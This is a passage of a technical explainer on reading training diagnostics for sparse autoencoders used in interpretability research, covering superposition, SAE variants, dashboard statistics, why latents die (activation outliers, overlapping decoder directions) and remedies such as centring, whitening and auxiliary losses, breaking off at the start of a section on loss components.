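# Training diagnostics for sparse autoencoders and other interpretability decompositions

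## What a sparse autoencoder does and what is logged while it trains

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. It is the most common kind of decomposition, which is a learned description of a network's activity or weights as a sum of simpler parts. The effort of training one varies widely. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the SAELens training library, a decent SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours to train on one graphics processor. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million hidden units, on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens.

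At either scale, nobody has a list of the parts the SAE should find, so people judge a run by the statistics logged during training. To interpret those statistics, you need to know what the SAE computes.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The individual entries of this vector are hard to interpret. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

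One explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in activation space, which need not line up with any single entry of the activation. On this view, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The network represents it by adding a vector with a fixed direction to the activation, and the vector is longer when the property is more strongly present. The whole activation is then roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. It reports good support for the hypothesis for some concepts and substantial evidence that others do not work this way.

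Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some of the directions must overlap. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

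Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Overlap causes interference because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore use the term superposition only when the directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error.

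This is possible because the features are rare. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features share one number, which one feature raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, a decoder that assigns positive values to one feature and negative values to the other recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, because it is wrong only when both occur together. The best linear decoder recovers 50% of the variance, however rare the features are.

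In many dimensions, the overlaps can also be small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial data, places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions to resemble real training. For those sizes, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review gives a lower bound on the largest overlap between any two features, a cosine similarity of only about 0.035.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise even when a model has enough neurons for all its features, and that SAEs can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

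### The equations, and one example worked through

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually several times wider than the activation. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes the latents' values $z$ from the activation $x$, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

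ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or fires. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction, the vector that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and the columns together make up the dictionary. In the classic version, training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

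The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents' values, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Raising $\lambda$ worsens the reconstruction, but fewer latents fire, which makes each of them easier to interpret.

Now take activations with two dimensions and a network with three features. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement, with the feature directions at 120° to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of them have cosine similarity −0.5. Suppose training has gone well, so the SAE's encoder and decoder both use these three vectors as their directions. Let the biases be zero and $\lambda$ be 0.1.

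A token has only feature 1, at strength 2, so its activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes the activation's dot product with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), the original activation. The error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 0.2.

The next token has feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, which gives an activation of (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only latent 1 fires, at 1.5 instead of 2. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75, a penalty of 0.15 and a loss of 0.90. Latent values of 2, 1 and 0 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly, but this encoder does not produce them in its single pass. If a token has all three features at equal strength, the three directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no decoder could distinguish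 it from a token with no features.

Two statistics follow from counting which latents fire. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The activation frequency of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Over $N$ tokens,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i(x_n) > 0], \qquad f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[z_i(x_n) > 0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Across the first two tokens of the example L0 is 1, although the tokens contain 1.5 features on average. Latent 1 has a frequency of 100% and the other two have 0%. The frequencies always add up to L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32 has an average frequency of 32/16,384, or about one token in 512.

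The example also shows two side effects of the L1 penalty. For the first token, the loss as a function of latent 1's value is $(2 - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which is smallest at $z = 1.95$. Training therefore pushes the latent slightly below the true strength of the feature, a bias known as shrinkage. The penalty can also fall without any gain in sparsity. If the encoder halves its output and the decoder direction doubles in length, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty halves. Most L1 implementations prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

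### How the variants enforce sparsity

Researchers want a low L0, but they penalise L1 instead because L0 is a count. A tiny change in a latent's value usually leaves the count unchanged, so L0 provides no gradient to train on. In an L1-trained SAE, the experimenter chooses $\lambda$, and the resulting L0 depends on $\lambda$, the data and the scale of the activations. A drifting L0 is therefore informative in these SAEs, though not in several newer variants.

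TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted to language models, drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter sets L0 directly. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term that helps revive inactive latents. An L0 of 32.0 in a TopK run with $k$ = 32 only confirms that the code works.

BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ fixes the average number of active latents per token, while the number for each token varies. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. The tokens with the fewest active latents were mostly the markers that open each text, where the activation carries little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that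 a token's active latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. L0 on new text is then close to $k$ but can drift from it.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) penalises L0 directly and estimates the missing gradient from values very close to a threshold. L0 is again an outcome of training, and the penalty coefficient that produces a given L0 differs between models. For an L0 near 16, Bussmann and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.004 on GPT-2 Small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B.

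Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation at several dictionary widths. In Decode Research's example configuration, the loss combines the errors from reconstructing with only the first 4,096 latents, with the first 8,192, and with all 16,384. This encourages general, frequently active latents near the start of the dictionary. That configuration uses BatchTopK's sparsity rule, so $k$ again sets the average L0. Because the training loss includes the smaller dictionaries' errors, a comparison with an ordinary SAE must use only the full-width error.

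Decode Research now labels the L1 and TopK variants as legacy and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. But TopK and published L1 dictionaries are still in use, so a reader of training logs will encounter all five variants.

### What a training dashboard shows

The exact selection differs between libraries and papers, but most dashboards contain some version of the following.

| Statistic | What it records |
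|---|---|
| Loss components | Reconstruction error, sparsity penalty (if any) and auxiliary term (if any), each as its own curve |
| Explained variance | The share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions reproduce |
| Loss recovered | How much of the damage from deleting a layer's activations disappears when the reconstructions stand in for them |
| L0 | Average number of active latents per token |
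| Activation frequency histogram | How many latents fire at each frequency, normally on a logarithmic scale |
| Dead latents | Latents that have not fired within a stated window of tokens |
| Dense latents | Latents that fire on more than a stated share of tokens |

The dead and dense counts depend on the thresholds the experimenter chooses. For dead latents, Gao and colleagues used a window of 10 million tokens, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) use the same number. In the latter, no run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints, which gives an idea of a healthy count. Researchers agree less on the threshold for dense latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count those that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

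*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) gives a complete training log for a TopK SAE applied to a video model. Training ran for ten epochs of about 24.6 million tokens each. Mean squared error fell from 3.384 to 3.095, and explained variance rose from 0.685 to 0.712. About four fifths of each improvement came by the end of the second epoch. Throughout training, L0 was 32.0, because TopK fixes it, and the dead count was 0.

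The most interesting column, which few dashboards include, is the number of different latents that fire anywhere in a video clip. It fell from 1,591 to 1,162, while the number of latents active per token stayed the same. Latents may have begun to track things that persist through a clip, or a smaller group of latents may have come to account for most activations. A frequency histogram would help distinguish between these explanations.

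Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) log far more in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They record percentiles as well as averages, several measures of how unevenly firing is spread over the latents, and each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary.

### Four ways for a decomposition to go wrong

People who say an SAE run has failed may mean any of four things, some of which are much easier to detect from the dashboard than others.

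The SAE may reconstruct activations poorly. Reconstruction error and explained variance measure this directly, and loss recovered measures how much the error affects the network's predictions.

A sparse autoencoder may also waste latents. Dead latents use memory and computation but contribute nothing, and the dead count measures them directly. Duplicate latents also waste capacity, but the dead count doesn't include them because they keep firing. To find duplicates, Barez and colleagues recommend looking for pairs of decoder directions with high cosine similarity.

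A harder problem is an SAE whose latents mix or misplace features. One latent may respond to two unrelated features, or fail to activate on some of the tokens where its feature is present. This can happen even in very simple conditions. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), a BatchTopK SAE trained on only 12 perpendicular features blended part of a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. *SynthSAEBench* can measure such errors because it uses artificial features, which are known, and so can score each latent as a detector of its best-matching true feature. In a real language model, the true features are unknown, so latents can't be scored this way. An odd L0 or histogram may be a reason to suspect that latents mix features, but neither measures this directly.

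An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without revealing their structure. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could do so perfectly. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE could have 360 latents, one for each degree of the circle, with only the best match firing. Every activation would then lie within half a degree of some decoder direction, and the squared error would be below 0.01% of the activation's squared length. L0 would be 1. If the three features occur in pairs at varied strengths, the activations cover the whole circle, so no latent is dead and none has to be dense. Almost every number on the dashboard would be excellent, but the dictionary would not show that there are three features. Only the cosine similarity between neighbouring directions, about 0.9998, would reveal the problem.

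Finally, a decomposition may describe the data rather than the network's computation. Activations carry much information about the input that later layers may ignore. If a latent fires reliably on French text, then French text leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, but the network may not use that trace. Loss recovered comes closest to testing whether it does, since it involves running the network on the reconstructions. However, it tests all the latents at once, and the 360-latent dictionary would do very well on it. Shi and colleagues accordingly treat the claim that a reconstruction preserves behaviour as weaker than the claim that the individual features explain it.

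Evidence for the stronger claim must come from interventions on single latents. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether the behaviour disappears when the latent is removed, whether activating the latent alone produces it, and whether the effect stays confined to the concept in question. These tests require extra runs of the network for each latent under study, and the standard dashboard does not include them.

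## Checking the activations and counting dead latents

Two SAEs with the same width, sparsity and training code can have very different numbers of dead latents if they train on different activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares TopK SAEs trained with one configuration on activations from models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

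In the badly affected layers, most latents were dead before the first training step. A single batch of activations is therefore enough to predict much of the problem, so it makes sense to check one before starting a training run.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying ReLU or TopK. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation is the dot product of the activation $x$ with the latent's encoder direction $w_i$, a random vector of length 1. If $\mu$ is the average activation over all tokens, the dot product splits into two parts:

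$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always close to 1,000, and the other 767 entries vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry has a shift of 10. Its signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the text only if its weight on the large entry is very close to zero.

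Simon and colleagues call such entries dimension-level outliers. They differ from the better-known spikes that appear on a few individual tokens, because they are large on every token and hardly vary. The authors measure their severity with one ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one for each entry of the activation. In the example, $\|\mu\|$ is 1,000 and $\|\sigma\|$ is about 28, so the outlier severity $\gamma$ is about 36. The severity is below 1 for the GPT-2 activations in the study and about 15 for AlphaFold3.

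### From outlier severity to the number of dead latents

A latent can be dead at the start for two reasons. Its pre-activation may be negative on every token, so ReLU always sets it to zero (dead by ReLU). In a TopK SAE, its pre-activation may instead be positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest (dead by TopK). The share of dead latents in each case follows from $\gamma$.

The dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed vector is approximately normally distributed. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts therefore have mean zero and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents. A typical latent's signal varies from token to token with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

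Now test a latent on $N$ tokens. The largest signal it gets is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $N$ = 100,000, $C$ is 4.26. If the shift is more negative than $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$, not even the largest signal can lift the pre-activation above zero. The share of latents with such a shift is

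$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the same formula applies to small and large models. The number of test tokens, $N$, also has little effect on $C$, which rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as $N$ goes from 10,000 to 1 million.

For TopK, a latent has to exceed a higher bar than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts dominate and almost the same $k$ latents come out on top for every token. The bar is then the value that only $k$ of the $n$ shifts exceed, which is $t_k\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Putting this bar in place of zero gives

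$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42. At a severity of 15, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284. The formulas give $\Phi(-0.284)$, or 39%, of latents dead by ReLU, and $\Phi(2.136)$, or 98%, dead by TopK. The 98% includes the 39%, since a latent that never rises above zero also never exceeds the higher TopK threshold.

| Outlier severity | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
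|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The bottom row is the case where the mean dominates the activations. Half of all random directions point away from the mean, so half of the latents are dead under ReLU. In a TopK SAE, only the 64 latents closest to the mean's direction ever fire. The TopK formula assumes a fixed threshold for firing, which is a good approximation only above a severity of about 3, so the 3% in the top row is rough.

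### How well the formulas predict real cases

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 model-layer pairs from 19 models. The rank correlation between outlier severity and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, which is strong for a ratio with no fitted parameters. A rank correlation measures only how well the ratio orders the layers, so a high value doesn't mean that the formulas predict the exact percentage of dead latents in any one layer.

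The ReLU formula tends to overestimate the number of dead latents. It assumes that the signal follows a normal distribution, but in some layers of ESM3 extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. In layer 29, the largest signal among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, which is enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead. At severities between 5 and 15, the worst-affected layers had 5–15% fewer latents dead by ReLU than predicted.

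To measure severity, the paper normalises each token's activation before computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$, even though the SAE trains on the original activations. Without this step, tokens with unusually long activation vectors inflate $\|\sigma\|$ more than $\|\mu\|$ and make the offset look smaller, although a token's length does not affect the ranking of its pre-activations. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, skipping normalisation reversed the relationship between severity and death across layers, giving a correlation of −0.61.

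### Why training is slow to repair the damage

Training only partly solves the problem, even though the SAE has biases that could cancel the shift. The two groups of dead latents recover at very different speeds.

Latents that are positive but never reach the top $k$ revive fairly quickly. At first, the latents that point towards the mean fire on every token and grow until they can reconstruct the mean. Their values then shrink, which lowers the value needed to reach the top $k$ and lets other latents in. In artificial data with a severity of 20, this took about 200,000 steps.

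Latents with negative pre-activations on every token depend on the decoder bias to recover. Many SAEs subtract this bias from the activation before encoding it, so the shift would disappear if the bias equaled $\mu$. But at a severity of 20, the bias had covered only about 90% of the distance to $\mu$ after 2 million steps. At 30 and above, it had covered 50–70%, and 75–90% of latents were still dead. With the bias frozen, the latents stuck below zero never recovered.

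The bias moves toward the mean slowly because the active latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. The latents learn it first because the gradient of an encoder weight includes the activation as a factor, so it grows with the size of the mean, while the gradient of the bias does not. With all the weights frozen, the bias came within about 1% of the mean in 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only about 87% of the distance to the mean after 1 million steps.

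Recovery also causes new deaths, because some of the dominant latents drop below zero and stop firing as they shrink. At a severity of 20 these losses cancelled about half of the TopK revivals, and at 30 they cancelled nearly all. The number of dead latents can therefore stay flat while many latents die and revive. Logging separate counts of latents that are never positive and latents that are sometimes positive but never make the top $k$ makes this turnover visible.

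Outlier severity predicts how many latents start dead, but how long they take to recover depends on the absolute size of the mean activation. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a severity of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean activation vector is 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of latents were dead on ESM3, while 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3.

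### What centring and whitening fix

The simplest remedy is to remove the mean before training starts. Mean-centring subtracts $\mu$ from every activation. Setting the decoder bias to $\mu$ at initialisation has the same effect in an SAE that subtracts this bias before encoding, and adds no computation at run time. In Simon and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

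The benefit of centring lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of an uncentred run, compared with almost none in a centred run. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also had at least one good detector for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE four times as wide had one for 73.

The mean can be a poor choice of centre because, in some models, a few tokens have enormous activations that pull it away from most of the others. At layer 3 of DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of dead latents from 58% to 92%. Centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero, and 500 tokens were enough to compute that median. Gao and colleagues had already initialised their bias to the geometric median in 2024.

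Centring can still leave most latents dead when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. In Evo1, a model of genomes, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance) account for 99% of the variance. Latents that happen to line up with those four get the largest pre-activations on every token, and the others never reach the top $k$. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to only 73%.

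Whitening removes this imbalance by rescaling every principal component to the same variance. It eliminated dead latents at initialisation in every model tested. It also changes the training objective, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance now counts just as much in the reconstruction error, whether or not it carries anything of interest. Partial whitening may be enough. On Evo1, the dead latents had disappeared by the time the variances were about 60% of the way to equality on a logarithmic scale.

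To find out whether a layer needs whitening, compute the effective rank of the centred activations:

$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total variance along component $j$. If all $d$ components have equal variance, $r$ equals $d$. If a single component has all the variance, $r$ is 1. In the study, centring alone left many dead latents when $r$ was below about 2% of the dimension, which would be about 15 for a model with 768 dimensions.

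Neither step protects a run from bad training settings. A centred SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, started with no dead latents but ended with about 80% dead under a strong L1 penalty. A learning rate that is too high can have the same effect. If the activations look fine but the dead count climbs during training, the L1 penalty and learning rate are the first settings to check.

### How the window changes the count

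A longer window gives rare latents more chances to fire, so it lowers the dead count. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent. The probability that it does not fire at all in $N$ tokens is

$$(1 - f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

For $f = 10^{-7}$ and a window of 10 million tokens, $fN$ is 1 and the probability is $e^{-1}$, so about 37% of such latents would look dead although they are working normally. The next table gives the share of living latents that would look dead for three windows in use. Simon and colleagues evaluate their SAEs on 100,000 tokens, *SynthSAEBench* uses 1 million samples for its dead-latent analysis, and Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens.

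| True frequency | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.005% | About 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A dead percentage means little without its window, and percentages from two papers are comparable only if their windows are similar. The short window is not a problem in Simon and colleagues' setting, where the counts had levelled off by about 100,000 tokens.

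Multiplying the window length in tokens by L0 and dividing by the number of latents gives the average number of firings per latent, a quick check on whether the window is long enough. With 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, a window of 100,000 tokens gives an average of about 780. With 16 million latents and an L0 of 32, the same window gives only 0.2, so most live latents would look dead. A window of 10 million tokens would raise the average to 20.

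Real text makes the problem worse because tokens are not independent. A latent for an unusual name may fire thirty times in one document and then not fire again for millions of tokens. A window therefore contains fewer independent chances to fire than it has tokens, so more live latents look dead than the formula predicts.

The count is also uninformative at the start of a run. If every latent's counter begins at zero, no latent can count as dead until a full window has passed. A window of 10 million tokens takes about 80 steps at Gao and colleagues' batch size of 131,072 tokens, but more than 2,400 steps at a batch size of 4,096. Some dashboards instead show the share of latents that did not fire in the current batch. Chaudhry and colleagues also log this share but warn that it is noisy, since it counts many latents that fire rarely as dead.

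### How the remedies work

A latent that never fires gets no gradient. Its value is zero on every token, so its decoder direction contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder weights leaves the value at zero. Researchers have developed several ways around this problem.

Resampling replaces dead latents' weights at intervals during training. The training code finds latents that have not fired within the window and inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, then points the dead latents' weights towards those inputs. Anthropic researchers used the method in 2023. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run when they trained L1 SAEs on GPT-2 Small for comparison. Each resampling changes the weights abruptly, so the loss and L0 curves are likely to jump at those steps.

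Adam, the usual optimiser, can undo a latent's revival. It keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, which become outdated while a latent is inactive. According to earlier work that Simon and colleagues review, the latent's next firing can then trigger an oversized update that makes it inactive again. A variant called SparseAdam avoids this by updating the averages only for latents that have a gradient.

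Ghost gradients, which Anthropic researchers proposed in early 2024, work continuously. They add a loss, and in its forward pass each dead latent's value is the exponential of its pre-activation, which is always positive. The dead latents then produce their own reconstruction, and its gradient reaches their weights. Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients did not revive latents whose pre-activations a large mean offset had pushed far below zero. They suspect the reason is that the exponential of a very negative number is almost zero.

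The AuxK loss, from Gao and colleagues, is a similar idea for TopK SAEs. At each step:

1. The SAE reconstructs the activation as usual, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. The code selects the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, where $k_{\text{aux}}$ is typically 512.
3. These latents produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. The squared difference $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$, times a small coefficient such as 1/32, goes into the loss.

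Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the SAE returns (2, 0), so the error is (0, 1). A dead latent with decoder direction (0, 1) has a pre-activation of 0.3, too small to make the top $k$. It reconstructs the error as (0, 0.3). The squared difference is 0.49, which adds about 0.015 to the loss. The gradient pushes the latent to respond more strongly to this kind of input. If its pre-activation grows large enough to make the top $k$, the latent starts to fire and learns in the ordinary way. The extra loss increases training compute by only about 10%.

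AuxK gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, because the code applies ReLU to those pre-activations too. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, it helped mainly by keeping more latents from dropping below zero while the selection threshold was falling. This worked well up to a severity of about 20 but hardly at all at 30 or more, where most of the stuck latents had been below zero from the start. On layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents to about 25%, while centring left almost none dead.

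Another remedy is to initialise the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, as Gao and colleagues did, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it writes. The two can diverge during training. This initialisation plausibly helps because a latent's firings then tend to reduce the error from the first step. If the two directions were unrelated, a firing would usually add a useless vector, and training would push the latent to stop firing.

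For L1 SAEs, raising the sparsity penalty gradually may be enough to prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* reports no trouble with them in standard L1 SAEs when the coefficient rises linearly from zero at the start of training, even without an auxiliary loss.

In 2024, only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE at the time were alive. That year, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without remedies in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small, and 7% with AuxK and the transposed initialisation in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents on GPT-4. These figures come from different experiments, so the GPT-2 runs, in which they added and removed the remedies one at a time, are better evidence that the remedies work. With either remedy in place, the dead count generally spiked early and then fell, so an early spike is no reason to stop a run.

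### Death from overlapping decoder directions

*Feature Starvation* (Chaudhry et al.) offers another explanation. For a given dictionary and activation, the ideal latent values are those that minimise the L1 loss. If two decoder directions nearly coincide, a tiny change in the activation can switch the ideal solution from one latent to the other. An SAE's encoder, a single linear map followed by ReLU, cannot reproduce such sudden switches. The paper argues that training instead pushes the unstable latents' pre-activations below zero, where they get no gradient. In a TopK SAE, latents with similar directions compete for the same places, and the same few keep getting them.

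To test this, they created data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active in each sample with strengths between 1 and 3. Each feature direction was a mixture of its own random vector and one vector shared by all features. They trained TopK SAEs on this data, deliberately without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Few latents died when the shared vector had no weight, but when it was strong enough to give the directions an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, 97.7% of latents were dead at an L0 of 16 and 96.5% at an L0 of 32.

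The test does not isolate overlap, though, because the common vector also creates a large mean. Sixteen features with an average strength of 2 add up to a component of about 30 along the common vector in every sample. Under the same recipe, the norm of the standard deviations is only about 3.4, so the outlier severity is about 9, compared with about 0.1 when the common vector has no weight. The TopK formula given earlier then predicts about 95% dead latents before any training, close to the share observed at the end of training. The decoder bias also started at zero, so it did not offset the mean. Repeating the test on centred data would show how many latents die because of overlap itself.

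The paper's own remedy adds a squared penalty on the latents' values, which makes the ideal solution change more smoothly. It also gives each latent its own L1 weight, low for latents that are usually active and high for those that are not. In the artificial test, this reduced the share of dead latents to about 41%.

The results on language models were mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method left 39–55% of latents dead, compared with 80–88% for TopK, but it reconstructed the activations much less accurately. At an L0 near 32, its explained variance was 0.20, against 0.51 for TopK. On the smaller Pythia 70M, the new method had fewer dead latents than TopK at an L0 near 32 (1.3% against 13.9%) but more at an L0 near 16 (6.6% against 2.3%). The TopK runs used neither AuxK nor the transposed initialisation, so these figures do not describe TopK as people normally train it.

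Whatever one makes of the theory, the list of extra health metrics is useful. These are the ones that add most to a dead count:

| Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | Of the latents that were dead in the previous window, the share that fired in the current one |
| Normalised entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ divided by the log of the number of latents, where $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all firings; 1 means that all latents fire equally often |
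| Gini coefficient | Inequality of the firing rates, from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (a few latents do almost all the firing) |
| Top-10% share | The share of all firings that comes from the most active tenth of the latents |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | For each decoder direction, the highest absolute cosine similarity with any other |
| Condition number | For the decoder directions active in a batch, the largest eigenvalue of their matrix of dot products divided by the smallest; a high value means that some directions are nearly redundant |

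A dead count can stay at 10% because the same latents remain dead or because latents keep dying and reviving, and the recovery rate distinguishes these cases. Measures of inequality show how unevenly activity is spread across the live latents. On Pythia 70M with an L0 of 128, only 12% of TopK latents were dead, but the most active tenth accounted for 86% of total activity, and the Gini coefficient was 0.90. The new method's SAE had 3% dead latents, a top-10% share of 48% and a Gini coefficient of 0.67.

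These measures have no known correct value. Some properties of text are far more common than others, so a dictionary that matched them perfectly would have unequal firing rates. A sudden change during a run, or a large gap between two otherwise similar runs, is more informative than the value itself.

### What a low dead count shows

A low dead count shows that the latents are in use, but not that they match the network's features or that the SAE is sparse. When Simon and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on centred AlphaFold3 activations, the share of dead latents fell to zero, but L0 rose above 640, ten times the target. Even dictionaries of random directions can have almost no dead latents.

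*SynthSAEBench* provides a clearer case, using artificial data. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They had no dead latents under any setting and reconstructed the activations better than any other type of SAE, but they recovered the true features poorly.

A latent can also do almost nothing without being counted as dead. In *SynthSAEBench*'s appendix on dead latents, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher settings, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These latents still fired, but much less often than once per window. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, take this as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. For Matryoshka SAEs, they introduced an auxiliary loss that computes a separate error for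 each dictionary width. It reduced dead latents and improved feature recovery, but some latents stayed dead.

The auxiliary loss may contribute to this, because a single firing resets a latent's counter, which removes the latent from the dead pool and ends the extra gradient. If the latent is not yet useful, it can stop firing again for another whole window. With a window of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires just often enough to avoid being counted as dead gets about 40 training examples in a run of 400 million tokens. The dead count doesn't distinguish it from a latent that fires on every hundredth token, so the difference is visible only in their activation frequencies.

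## Reading the loss and the reconstruction scores

A run whose latents are nearly all alive can still reconstruct the activations badly. The total training loss is a poor guide because it adds up terms that ought to behave differently. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

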